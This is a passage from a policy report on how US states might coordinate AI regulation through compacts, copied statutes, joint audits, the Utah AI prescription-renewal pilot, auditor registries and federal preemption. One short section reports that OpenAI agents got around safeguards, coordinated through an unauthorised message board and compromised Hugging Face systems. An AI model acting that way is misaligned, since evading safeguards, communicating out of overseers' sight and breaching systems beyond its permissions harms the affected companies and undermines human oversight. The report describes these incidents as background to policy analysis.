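Another state might also hesitate to rely on an Illinois audit because it might see only redacted documents. Illinois gives the auditor access to unredacted documents and bars the auditor from having financial ties to the developer, but the developer can remove trade secrets and security details from the version it publishes and sends to the state. The audit also tests whether the developer has complied with the act's transparency requirements, not whether its models are safe. Recognition would also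 depend heavily on the quality of the auditors.

Impact assessments, in which a company examines how an automated tool could harm the people it affects, are even harder to recognise. A hiring tool may work differently with different applicants, so an employer's test for bias among warehouse applicants in Denver may not predict the results for office jobs in Chicago. States could share the parts of an assessment that describe how a tool works and what data trained it, and still require local results. This partial recognition is probably the most that states with different discrimination rules could accept.

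### Joint investigations

Attorneys general enforce the main penalties in all three frontier laws, so they would be the obvious participants in any joint investigation. An investigation could begin when one of them had good reason to suspect a violation, perhaps because an incident report contradicted the developer's published framework. The members would choose a lead state, whose staff would request documents once, and the other states would help interview witnesses within their borders. The investigation would end with shared findings of fact, which each attorney general could use to seek a penalty under state law.

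Employees are likely to be important witnesses, and the laws protect them unevenly. SB 53 protects certain safety employees who disclose serious dangers to California's attorney general, federal authorities or senior colleagues, but it does not mention officials from other states. An engineer in San Francisco who spoke to an investigator from Illinois might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place. A compact could remove this doubt by protecting disclosures to investigators from any member state.

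A court could still reject the findings. Of the three laws, only New York's expressly allows a developer to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm. In the warehouse example, the developer might argue in a New York court that the warehouse's software was to blame, even after investigators had rejected that explanation. Members could agree to treat the findings as conclusive, but only if the developer had already had a fair chance to challenge them.

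Attorneys general can already cooperate voluntarily, so a compact would help most when one state has important records that it would otherwise have no duty to share.

### AI systems doing licensed work

Some AI systems do work that states normally reserve for licensed people. In Utah, a system from the health technology company Doctronic renews prescriptions that a licensed clinician has already written. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy presents its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* as the state's first such agreement for prescription renewals.

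The pilot is narrow. Medical Economics (2026) reports that it covers patients with chronic conditions who are stable on their treatment, and excludes new diagnoses, higher-risk drugs and drugs that need regular laboratory tests. The system must refer a patient to a human physician if it detects a possible drug interaction or the patient reports worrying symptoms. It can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, and the company has limited it to 191 common drugs, including psychiatric medications and birth control, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

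The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) published the agreement, which is between that office, Doctronic and the state's professional licensing division. It lasts 12 months from signing. Open Minds' *Draft Agreement Between The Utah Office Of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* dates the signing to October 2025. If that date is right, the original term has ended and any continuation would need an extension.

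The licence analogy works much better for AI systems that prescribe than for frontier models. States already ban unlicensed prescribing, so permission is worth having, and a state can stop a system from operating there by withdrawing it. The home state could be the one that supervised the trial, wherever the company had its headquarters.

Under a compact, a company would submit its home-state agreement, the exact version of its system, the list of drugs, the arrangements for referring patients to physicians and the results so far. The commission would check that the trial had met common requirements. Idaho, for example, could then grant a compact privilege for that version and those drugs, and its residents could use the system to renew prescriptions. A major update would suspend the privilege until the home state had reviewed it. Federal rules on prescriptions and medical software would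 still apply.

This plan would probably fail first at the medical boards. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) acknowledges that 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter in April 2026 raising concerns about the pilot. A board in Idaho would have little reason to trust an approval that most of Utah's board had questioned. One disputed point was what patient information the system should have. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether the pilot should require access to health records from the patient's usual in-person provider.

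After five months, clinicians who reviewed the system's recommendations had agreed with most of them, according to TechTarget. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because most renewals for stable patients are probably appropriate, so a system that approved every request might also have agreed with the clinicians most of the time. It would be more informative to know how often the system approved a renewal that a clinician would have refused, and what happened to those patients. A compact could require every trial to report both before another state accepted it.

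### Objections and replies

Bores and colleagues expect AI to advance faster than governments can act, which is why they appealed to companies directly. Compacts are slow even by the standards of government, and one on AI could easily take several years to start work. This delay is a serious objection to any compact that fixes technical details in its text, but a weaker one to a shared incident office, because state laws would stay in force while legislatures debated the compact. The drafters could also let the compact take effect with as few as two members.

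A common standard may also be weak, because every legislature has to accept it. The evidence from the frontier laws is mixed. New York gave up much of its original bill to match California, but Illinois then went further than either. Letting members exceed the compact's minimum duties would reduce the risk, although companies would still face some differences between states.

Party politics could limit membership. Democrats control the governorship and legislature in all three states with frontier laws, so a compact confined to those states would look partisan. But some Republicans support similar rules. A Republican, Sarah Lightner, introduced Michigan's audit bill (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) describes the Illinois act in neutral terms.

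Support for state authority over AI is wider than support for any particular rule. PYMNTS calls the states' defence of that authority broadly bipartisan. MeriTalk reports that Attorneys General Jackson, a North Carolina Democrat, and Brown, a Utah Republican, signed a letter against the federal moratorium. But a legislator can want states to have this authority and still prefer that they rarely use it. The American Legislative Exchange Council, a group that writes model laws for mostly conservative legislators, promotes a bill that would make agencies show a compelling interest before they impose new rules on AI tools. The group warns in its policy toolkit that broad licensing regimes could keep new companies out, according to Broadband Breakfast's *American Legislative Exchange Council Releases State Artificial Intelligence Policy Toolkit*. Legislators who agree might accept a shared incident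 office but would almost certainly reject a commission that could block the release of a model.

Some critics fear that a few large states will govern everyone else. *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"* argues that Sacramento and Albany should not dictate national AI policy and that companies will have to follow the most aggressive state's rules everywhere. To some extent this has already happened, and Capitol News Illinois describes a de facto national standard. A compact could address the concern about who decides by giving Ohio or Utah a vote on rules that now reach them through California's influence on companies. But it would not address Thierer's other complaint, that the rules are too burdensome, and a successful compact might spread them further.

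States also have too few people who understand frontier models. The dispute over Utah's pilot, which concerned one company and one routine task, drew in an AI office, a licensing division and a medical board. If every state hired its own specialists, the states would compete with one another and with AI companies that pay much more. A compact would let them share a team, as the insurance compact does. Six specialists at $300,000 a year each, for example, would cost $1.8 million a year, or $600,000 per state with three members and $180,000 with ten. A team of that size could check filings and compare incidents, but it could not test every new model.

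## Coordination without a compact: matching statutes and joint supervision

States do not need a compact to make their laws alike. California enacted its frontier AI law in September 2025, and Illinois became the third state with one about nine months later. Licensure compacts, by contrast, have taken three to six years to go from final text to first use. In other fields, state agencies share investigations and examinations by agreement, often without new legislation. The weakness of all these methods is that each state can stop cooperating when it likes.

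### How New York and Illinois borrowed from California

New York's legislature passed its frontier bill in June 2025, before California's SB 53 became law. Engine's *How 2025 state legislative sessions grew the AI patchwork* (2025) describes the New York bill as closer to SB 1047, a stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed. In July 2025, however, the Carnegie Endowment found that SB 53 shared several important features, including transparency requirements, with the New York bill and one in Michigan.

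A bargain between New York's governor and legislators closed most of the gap with California's law. New York governors often sign a bill on condition that the legislature amends it early the next year. The *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker 2026* (2026) lists the RAISE Act as signed, with a note that an agreed amendment would follow. Governor Kathy Hochul's power to veto the original bill probably helped her get much of California's wording into the final law.

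Illinois legislators could then draw on two existing laws. They took the revenue threshold and the list of reportable incidents from California, and the 72-hour deadline and disclosure statement from New York. Their main addition was a yearly audit. Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *1,000 AI Bills*, had already objected to a similar requirement in New York's original bill, predicting that if several states passed such laws, developers would need different auditors in different states, each using different measures. So far only Illinois requires an audit, but the prediction could come true if Michigan passes its pending bill with a different test.

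Lawyers disagree about how well the copying has worked. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the three laws substantially harmonised, while Levi and colleagues write that the Illinois act adds to an "emerging patchwork". The definitions are substantially harmonised, but the audit does add to the patchwork. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* calls the definitions, requirements and enforcement "nearly identical". That overstates the similarity, because California's deadline for reporting incidents is much longer.

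Copied laws can also affect states that never passed one. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest common standard even outside the three states. According to MultiState, OpenAI has endorsed this approach, which it calls "reverse federalism". People in Ohio could therefore benefit from safety frameworks that California and New York require, although Ohio's attorney general could not enforce those states' laws.

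Engine argues that the shared template may suit the largest developers but should worry the start-ups that build on their models. The effect on them is probably indirect, because the largest developers could pass on their costs or restrict how customers use a model.

### Accepting a federal standard, or another state's

The three frontier laws also allow for a national standard. Their interoperability provisions let a developer choose to follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document that a state agency has approved. A developer that breaches its chosen standard violates state law. In Illinois, the emergency management agency must consult the attorney general and list the qualifying documents on its website, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

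Federal agencies usually cannot punish a company merely for ignoring guidance. But if a developer chose to follow a designated guidance document, a state could enforce that guidance as a duty.

The states could disagree about whether to accept the same federal rule. Suppose a federal agency required developers to report serious incidents within seven days. California could accept that in place of its 15-day rule, but New York and Illinois would probably have to reject it as weaker than their 72-hour rule. A 48-hour federal deadline could satisfy all three if the federal definition of an incident was broad enough.

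Morrison Foerster argues that these provisions make a court less likely to find that a future federal law has displaced the state laws by implication. But KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) says it is unclear whether the option to defer to federal rules reduces the risk of preemption. The provisions would not save the state laws if Congress expressly overrode them.

None of the three provisions covers another state's law, but a legislature could extend its own provision to do so. A separate Illinois bill offers a precedent for recognizing rules other than federal ones. It would treat some developers as meeting one of its duties if they agreed to be bound by safety requirements adopted under the European Union's AI Act.

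For incident reports, recognition would initially work in only one direction. California could accept a report a developer made to New York within 72 hours, but a report made to California on the fifteenth day would be too late for New York. California should also require a copy of the New York report, because its emergency office might otherwise never learn of the incident.

States could probably recognise one another's laws this way without forming a compact, since each could repeal its provision alone, as with the reciprocal banking laws in *Northeast Bancorp*. It would be riskier for California to accept in advance whatever New York later requires, because a court could see that as handing California's lawmaking power to New York's legislature. California could reduce that risk by having a state agency approve each version of New York's rules, as the existing provisions do for federal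 rules.

### The legislators' working group

The frontier laws converged without a formal drafting body. Laws on algorithmic discrimination had one, the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group, but fared worse.

In IAPP's *Why now is the time to act on US state AI legislation*, an open letter from late 2024, 62 legislators from 32 states set out the group's aims. They wrote that they had worked together since 2022 and expected Congress not to act. They agreed that people should know when AI is making an important decision about them, and that such systems need human oversight. They planned to release draft bills by early January 2025 and take comments in online sessions. Frazier and Thierer, who oppose this kind of regulation, put the group's reach at more than 45 states in May 2025 and describe its goal as a uniform AI discrimination law.

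The members had not promised to pass any legislation. According to the letter published by IAPP, a model bill from some members "does not imply endorsement" by the others. The group also relied on the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank that convened its meetings but later withdrew. A compact commission would be a separate legal entity and could raise its own money, so losing one sponsor would matter less.

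Three of the signatories had very different results. Robert Rodriguez had already sponsored Colorado's 2024 law. Virginia's legislature passed a similar bill from Michelle Lopes Maldonado in 2025, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it. In Texas, Giovanni Capriglione began with a broad bill and ended with the much narrower act now in force.

Colorado's version did not last either. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which campaigns for free enterprise, the AI company xAI sued on 9 April 2026, and the U.S. Department of Justice joined the case against the state two weeks later. That same day Colorado's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement, and three days later the court blocked it completely.

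The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* (2026) reports that business, education and consumer advocates had spent five months negotiating a replacement for Colorado's 2024 AI law at the governor's request. The new law replaced the old one in May, so states that had copied the 2024 text would no longer have matched Colorado.

The subject of the legislation may explain more of this failure than the group's methods do. A discrimination law can affect any employer or landlord that uses an automated tool, while the frontier laws place their main duties on a handful of companies. Legislators can copy a law more easily when fewer local businesses object to it.

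### The governors' council

In October 2026, Maryland's Democratic governor, Wes Moore, started a governors' council on AI with Indiana's Republican governor, Mike Braun, according to the Associated Press' *Wes Moore Forms Bipartisan Governors Group on AI, Citing Federal Inaction* (2026). Governors Josh Stein of North Carolina and Spencer Cox of Utah also lead the council. On 22 November it published principles that aim to "promote consistency across state frameworks", in the words of the National Governors Association's *Governors Call for AI Action* (2026).

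*Humans must stay in control* (Stanciuc 2026) summarises the six principles. Federal and state rules should not duplicate or contradict each other, and should not favour large companies over small ones. Safeguards should match risks for which there is credible evidence, and governments should review them as the technology changes. Policies should promote innovation while protecting the public, and workers facing disruption should get help. Under the remaining principle, the federal government would handle national and international risks from developing AI, and states would govern how people and organisations use it.

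That division could be awkward for California, New York and Illinois, because their frontier laws regulate development. None of the four governors who lead the council comes from those states. But the council also wants independent safety reviews of advanced models and mandatory reports of serious incidents, so it shares many of the three laws' goals.

The principles don't bind any state, and they don't include a bill that a legislature could pass. Charles (2026), in *Governors Admit They Don't Understand AI*, criticises the governors for demanding a say in regulating a technology that they concede government doesn't understand well enough. But that lack of understanding may be a better reason for states to share technical staff than to leave AI unregulated.

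Governors can act quickly on their own. In the month before the council formed, governors in Maryland, California, Illinois, Oregon and Virginia issued executive orders on AI or took similar steps, the Associated Press reports. These orders can become outdated quickly. Moore called parts of his 2024 order "antiquated now". A new governor can usually revoke a predecessor's order, so matching orders would be less durable than matching statutes.

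### A request for companies to coordinate

The sponsors of the frontier laws have also tried to coordinate the companies. On 3 September 2026, Bores and colleagues asked frontier developers for a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework that would last until progress on safety had clearly overtaken the race for more capable models. Of the five people who signed the request, two were from New York, two from Illinois and one, Senator Scott Wiener, from California.

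Recent incidents prompted the request. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, 2026) cites reports that OpenAI agents got around safeguards, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The five legislators gave the states no part in negotiating, checking or enforcing the framework, but state laws could supply some enforcement. California can penalise a large developer for failing to follow its published safety framework, so a pacing commitment in that document would be legally binding. This safeguard would be limited, because the developer could still revise its safety framework if it published the change and its reasons.

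### Joint examinations of companies

State financial regulators work together more closely to supervise companies than the AI agencies do. A mortgage lender or money-transfer company usually needs a licence from each state where it does business. Since 2008, companies have been able to apply through the Nationwide Multistate Licensing System, which state regulators run through their association, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors. A company enters its information once and selects the states where it wants a licence, but each state's regulator still charges a fee and decides whether to grant one.

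The system began with seven states. Later in 2008, Congress required mortgage loan originators across the country to register through it, which explains much of its growth. An AI filing system might spread more slowly without a similar federal requirement.

In 2020 state regulators introduced a single joint examination for each of 78 large payments and cryptocurrency companies, which together moved more than $1 trillion a year. Many of these companies operated in at least 40 states and could face separate examinations in each. One state now leads a team of examiners from several states, and the other states rely on the team's work. Each state still issues its own licences and can act alone.

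Joint supervision can also lead to joint penalties. In January 2025, 48 state regulators settled with Block, the company behind the payment service Cash App, over weak controls against money laundering. Block agreed to pay $80 million and hire an independent consultant to review its controls. New York's Department of Financial Services reached its own $40 million settlement three months later. That department will house New York's AI office, so the state may be as willing to act separately on AI.

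New York and Illinois could agree on a common disclosure form without a compact, because each law lets an agency decide what the form must contain. Joint examinations would be harder. Financial regulators can inspect a company's records because they license it, while the agencies that administer the frontier AI laws mostly receive what developers send them. Legislatures would have to give those agencies similar powers before states could examine developers jointly.

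Agencies also cannot agree to do what their statutes forbid. New York could share its incident reports with California, but California could not share its own until its legislature changed the law.

### Joint action by attorneys general

State attorneys general often investigate a company together. A few states lead the work, request documents and negotiate, and the others decide whether to join the lawsuit or settlement. In 2022, 40 attorneys general settled with Google for $391.5 million over how it tracked users' locations, after an investigation led by Oregon and Nebraska. Google also agreed to give users clearer information about tracking, so the settlement changed the company's conduct without any state passing a new law.

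States that cooperate may still sue separately. When attorneys general sued Meta in October 2023 over its effects on young users, 33 states filed one federal complaint and several others sued in their own courts. A developer could face the same mix of cases after a serious AI incident.

Attorneys general have started to cooperate on AI too. In November 2025, Jeff Jackson of North Carolina and Derek Brown of Utah announced a task force that included OpenAI and Microsoft. The companies can offer technical knowledge, but an attorney general who might later sue them would need to keep investigations separate from the task force.

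Joint action works best where states already have similar laws. Nearly every attorney general can challenge a developer for deceiving consumers, but only those in California, New York and Illinois can penalise one for failing to report a safety incident under a frontier law. Joint cases also usually begin after something has gone wrong and can take years, so they are a poor substitute for sharing incident reports within days.

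### How the methods compare, and how copied laws drift

| Method | Speed | Uniformity | Durability | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied statutes | Months to a few years | High at first | Any legislature can change its law | Each state enforces its own law |
| Interoperability provisions | Fast once a federal standard exists | High if agencies accept the same standard | An agency may withdraw its approval | A breach violates state law |
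| Agreements between agencies | Fast if the powers already exist | Common procedures, but different laws | Agencies can leave | Each state uses its own powers |
| Joint action by attorneys general | Often years per case | Shared terms for one company | Lasts as long as the case or settlement | Strong, through the courts |
| Working groups and principles | Weeks or months | Low | Depends on members and sponsors | None |

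Copied statutes offer the best mix of speed and enforcement, but any one state can end their uniformity by amending its own law. The California, New York and Illinois laws started with the same definition. If California lowered its computing threshold from 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁵ in 2027 while the other two states kept theirs, a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would fall under California's law alone.

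Agencies and courts can create further differences through how they interpret the statutes. New York's office might decide that the undefined phrase "loss of control" covers any model that does not respond to a stop command, while an Illinois court might require proof that nobody could shut the model down. A developer could then have to report the same injury in one state but not the other.

A compact's shared commission could settle such questions for all its members. Without one, the three states' agencies could still agree to share draft rules before adopting them and to publish joint guidance on common terms. A state could choose a different rule, but these steps would help prevent accidental differences.

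## Standards bodies and independent auditors

States can also keep their laws aligned by referring to the same technical standard and letting an outside body update it. Texas and Montana both refer to the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the federal standards agency. Private auditors could then check a company's compliance on behalf of several states. Neither method requires an interstate compact, but both give outsiders some of the work that legislatures and agencies would otherwise do.

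### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

The NIST framework is voluntary, but it gains legal force when a legislature or a customer attaches consequences to it.

In Montana, according to the Cato Institute, a company that uses AI to control critical infrastructure must write a risk-management policy that considers guidance such as the latest NIST framework. The company could consider the guidance and still reject much of it. Illinois's frontier law is looser still, because it requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards but does not name any.

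Customers can impose stricter requirements by contract. The NIST framework increasingly serves as a baseline in procurement and contracts, according to K&L Gates' *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* (2026). A hospital chain could require every supplier of AI tools to follow the framework and sue any that did not for breach of contract. It could use the same contract in every state where it operates, whatever each state's law required.

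The Texas safe harbour has a more direct effect. Suppose a company's internal review finds that one of its teams deliberately set a hiring tool to reject older applicants, which the state's AI act forbids. The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025) shields the company from liability if it substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile, a supplement to the main framework, or with another recognised framework. The clause does not expressly require the company to fix the tool. A court might be reluctant to protect a company that kept using it, and other discrimination laws would still apply.

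Following the framework adds less protection than this suggests. The same clause protects a company that discovers a violation through its own testing or someone else's complaint, whether or not it follows any framework. A company can also avoid a lawsuit by correcting a violation within 60 days of being notified by the attorney general. The framework therefore matters most when an internal review finds a violation that the company cannot correct. Each such violation carries a penalty of $80,000 to $200,000.

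Colorado's 2024 AI act protected companies that followed the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, but the state no longer offers this protection, according to GLACIS (2026), a company that sells AI compliance services. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains that the 2026 replacement also dropped the act's broad duty of reasonable care and its mandatory impact assessments.

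A safe harbour is most useful when the underlying duty is vague. A company cannot easily predict whether a court will consider its care reasonable, but it can tell whether it sent a rejected applicant an explanation within 30 days, as the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires. The law does let companies rely on some existing federal rules. For example, a lender that sends a credit notice under federal law does not have to send a second one if the first contains everything Colorado requires.

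### What the two main standards leave open

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, sets out four tasks for companies: assigning responsibility for AI risks, identifying whom a system could harm, measuring those risks, and deciding which to deal with first. The Generative AI Profile, from July 2024, suggests actions for 12 risks, including false information and help with making weapons. NIST does not certify companies, and it leaves them to decide how much risk to accept.

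The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. The standard sets requirements for how a company manages AI. The company must have an AI policy, assess the risks of its systems and their effects on people, audit itself, and correct failures. A private certification body can check compliance and issue a certificate. But the company chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers, and the standard sets no minimum test score for an AI model.

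Two companies could therefore both conform to the same standard and still differ greatly in safety. Suppose each sells a companion chatbot that should recognise messages from users who are thinking about suicide and suggest a crisis line. Both companies put a manager in charge, list the risk, test the chatbot every month, and fix it when it falls below their target. One company aims to recognise 99% of these messages, and the other aims for 90%. If both just meet their targets, the first chatbot misses 100 of every 10,000 such messages and the second misses 1,000.

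A state that referred only to these standards could make companies' procedures more alike, but making their products equally safe would require a standard with a specified test and a pass mark. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, has the most relevant experience for frontier models. By May 2026, it had begun making voluntary agreements with developers to evaluate their models for national security risks, including cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, according to K&L Gates.

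These evaluations are of limited use to states. A developer can decline a voluntary agreement, and an agreement between a developer and a federal agency gives Illinois no right to see the results. The focus on national security also leaves out most of what states regulate, such as hiring tools and children's chatbots.

### How the Illinois audit works

Financial audits are the usual model for AI audits. Citizen Portal reported that the head of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, told a California hearing that businesses could not function without audited financial statements. But AI auditors have far fewer rules for what to check than accountants, whose rules are long established.

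The yearly audits in Illinois begin in 2028, and a company that becomes a large developer after that has 90 days before the duty applies. The Illinois General Assembly text requires auditors to have experience employing or hiring experts in frontier-model safety and to follow "generally accepted auditing standards". The audit section does not name a body to accredit auditors or say which standards count, so two competent auditors could use quite different methods.

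The developer chooses and pays the auditor. It cannot make the fee depend on the result, but the audit section does not stop it from replacing an auditor after a critical report. An auditor that wants the next year's contract therefore has a reason to be lenient. A state could reduce this pressure by assigning auditors or requiring multiyear contracts.

The auditor checks whether the developer has published an adequate safety framework and followed it. If the developer committed in its framework to test for biological-weapons risks before each release and skipped a test, the auditor should report it. A developer that commits to very little in its framework could pass the audit by doing very little. The audit does not directly cover the separate duty to report incidents, although the auditor would check whether the developer followed its own procedures for handling them.

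A developer can protect its secrets by requiring auditors to read documents on its premises without taking notes. The auditor's report must state whether the developer substantially complied, explain any serious departures, describe the methods used, and identify everyone who worked on the audit. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

A bad report does not automatically lead to a penalty or stop a model's release. The attorney general would have to bring a case, but a signed report that lists a developer's failures would be a useful start on one.

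### State approval of auditors

Unlike Illinois, California does not require frontier developers to have audits, but on 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws to regulate the people who perform AI audits.

California's AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors. From January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct certain audits without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors must avoid relationships that would compromise their independence, and may not seek a job with a company while auditing it. The public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the registry.

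The registry may not cover the Illinois audits, even for developers in San Francisco. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), which contains the text of the second law, defines the relevant audits as those of controls "necessary for compliance with state law". Here "state law" probably means California law. If the registry law uses the phrase in the same way, an unregistered auditor could still audit a San Francisco developer for Illinois.

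The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the registry as premature because the field had no objective standards for judging auditors. The second law partly answers this objection. By January 2028, a year before the registration requirement begins, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for "independent verification organisations", private bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency can suspend or end an organisation's designation for reasons such as conflicts of interest or poor cybersecurity. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes the scheme as voluntary, and no company has to hire one of these organisations.

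Legislators weakened the second law considerably before they passed it. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes an early version in which a private body could certify an AI model as safe. If the model later injured someone, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, and the injured person would have had to prove otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in such a case but does not decide it. This makes it harder for a lenient verifier to shield an unsafe developer, but it gives developers less reason to hire any verifier.

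| | Illinois audit | California verification | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves the auditor? | No named body | Government Operations Agency | A national accreditation body, if the certifier seeks accreditation |
| What does the auditor examine? | Whether the developer follows its safety framework and publishes the required reports | Risks of an AI system or model | How the company manages AI |
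| Who pays? | The developer | The company that asks for the assessment | The company |
| Who sees the result? | The public and the state see a redacted report | The law does not require publication | Usually the company, which can show customers the certificate |
| Is it compulsory? | Yes, for large frontier developers | No | Only if a law or contract requires it |

Other legislatures have considered licensing verification organisations. Ohio's House Bill 628 would require the attorney general to license them (Ohio General Assembly). Minnesota legislators introduced a licensing bill in March 2026 (Legiplex, *Minnesota Senate Bill SF4636*, 2026). Neither bill appears to have become law. Virginia has enacted only a study. *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (Virginia General Assembly, 2026) requires a legislative commission to assess whether a verification scheme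 would be feasible. In Congress, the draft Great American AI Act would go further and require large frontier developers to hire federally licensed verifiers, according to DLA Piper (2026).

If several states licensed verifiers, they would need common criteria to keep developers from favouring the most lenient state. They might also save money by sharing a registry. California's agency estimated that an earlier version of its registry would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). If 50 auditors registered, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year to cover that cost.

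### A standards institute run by the states

States could also write the standards themselves. In a Tech Policy Press essay, *Do We Need a 'NIST for the States'?*, Lenhart (2025) proposed that states active in technology regulation create an association for this purpose or expand an existing one. The association would carry out shared research, publish common frameworks, and represent the states in international standards bodies.

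Lenhart, a former technology adviser in the White House and Congress, was responding partly to federal cuts. NIST's international work relied on outside research, much of it funded by the National Science Foundation, which had reduced its support for research on AI ethics. Lenhart also argued that states could bring laws to international negotiations and align them with those of other countries, while federal officials could offer only values and frameworks.

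The essay leaves open who would pay for the institute, who would govern it, and how it would align state laws. Funding would probably be the hardest question to settle. If the institute cost as much as California's auditor registry is estimated to cost, and 20 states split the bill, each would owe $250,000 to $500,000 a year. That is roughly nine to eighteen times what each would pay for a commission the size of the occupational therapy compact's. Grants from AI companies could cover the difference but would make the institute's standards harder to trust.

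The institute would also need some source of authority. Without legislation, its frameworks would be voluntary, like NIST's, and states could ignore any they disliked. A compact could commit members to fund the institute and consider its standards, while leaving each legislature to decide whether to adopt them. This would avoid most of the delegation problem that the insurance compact faced in Colorado.

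International representation could be difficult too. ISO has one member per country, and the American National Standards Institute, a private non-profit, holds the US seat. A state institute could send experts to the committees that prepare US positions, but it would have no vote of its own at ISO.

### Are outside standards better than detailed statutes?

Standards bodies can draw on engineers whom few state agencies could afford to hire. They can also revise a document without waiting for a legislature, which matters in Texas, where lawmakers meet in regular session only every two years. And a company can show the same ISO certificate to customers in Texas, Germany and Japan, whereas a Texas statute has no authority abroad.

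The engineers who write standards often work for the companies that the standards will affect. California's law on verification organisations requires working groups to include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. Competitors may catch one another's self-serving proposals, but they also share an interest in standards that are cheap to meet. Consumer groups can rarely afford to send someone to years of technical meetings. A state could pay for them to take part and require the standards body to explain why it rejected any of their proposals.

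Standards bodies can also be slow. An ISO standard commonly takes about three years because the participating countries have to reach broad agreement. European standards bodies missed an April 2025 deadline for standards to support the European Union's AI Act. NIST published its generative AI supplement only 18 months after its main framework, but it is a government agency and does not need companies' agreement.

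References to "recognised" standards also produce little uniformity because so many standards exist. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank et al., 2025) cites a collection of more than 1,400 international standards related to AI and finds that companies are unsure which to follow and whom to hire to check their compliance. The Texas safe harbour accepts frameworks other than NIST's but does not list them, so a company could choose the least demanding one that a court might accept. Naming one or two standards would give states more uniformity but somewhat less flexibility.

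Enforcement depends on whoever adopts the standard. ISO cannot fine a company, and a certification body can do little more than withdraw its certificate. A customer can end a contract, but people who never signed one, such as rejected job applicants, usually need a state to act for them.

The remaining difficulty is legal, because a statute that requires companies to follow the latest version of a private standard lets the private body change their duties without a legislative vote. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court rejected this arrangement in its 2017 decision on the medical guide for workers' compensation, and the legislature responded the next year by naming a particular edition. In *Texas Boll Weevil Eradication Foundation v. Lewellen* (1997), the Texas Supreme Court held that courts should examine delegations to private bodies more closely than delegations to public agencies, and it struck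 down a private foundation's power to charge cotton growers for pest control.

The Texas AI act refers to the "most recent version" of the NIST profile, but it is less open to legal challenge because NIST is a public agency and a company can ignore the profile and still obey the act. The reference still gives federal officials influence over a defence under Texas law. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called on NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its main framework. If NIST made similar changes to the profile, the conditions for the Texas defence would change without a vote by the Texas legislature.

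A legislature can avoid this by naming a dated edition, but AI develops so quickly that the edition could soon be out of date. It could instead let a state agency decide whether to adopt each new edition, as the frontier laws' interoperability provisions do for federal standards. If several states did this, their agencies would have to make the same decision at about the same time, or companies would face different editions in different states. The agencies would also need to make the text available to the public for free, because ISO sells its standards and people should not have to buy a copy to learn what the law requires.

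## Federal preemption and compacts approved by Congress

Congress can override any state AI law, including one that several states have enacted as a compact. Members of Congress tried to override state AI laws in 2025 and have proposed narrower measures since, but none had become law by early December 2026. The leading bills would now set a federal minimum that states may exceed. If Congress passed one of them, it could also approve an AI compact in advance, as it once encouraged states to form compacts on radioactive waste.

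### How federal law displaces state law

The Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law. Congress can explicitly displace state laws in a statute, which lawyers call express preemption. For example, the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 stopped states from regulating airlines' "rates, routes, or services" (Bullock, *AI Federalism*, 2025).

Under field preemption, a court infers from very thorough federal regulation that Congress meant to exclude state law. Courts have read the Atomic Energy Act to bar state laws on the construction and operation of nuclear plants, as well as state laws motivated by fear of radiation. But in 1983 the U.S. Supreme Court let California block new nuclear plants for economic reasons, because the federal field was nuclear safety, not the whole power industry. Congress has passed no general AI statute, so no such field exists for AI.

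Conflict preemption applies when a company cannot obey both the federal and the state law, or when the state law would obstruct Congress's goals. If a federal law forbade developers to tell anyone outside the federal government about a stolen model, New York could not require them to report the theft to the state within 72 hours.

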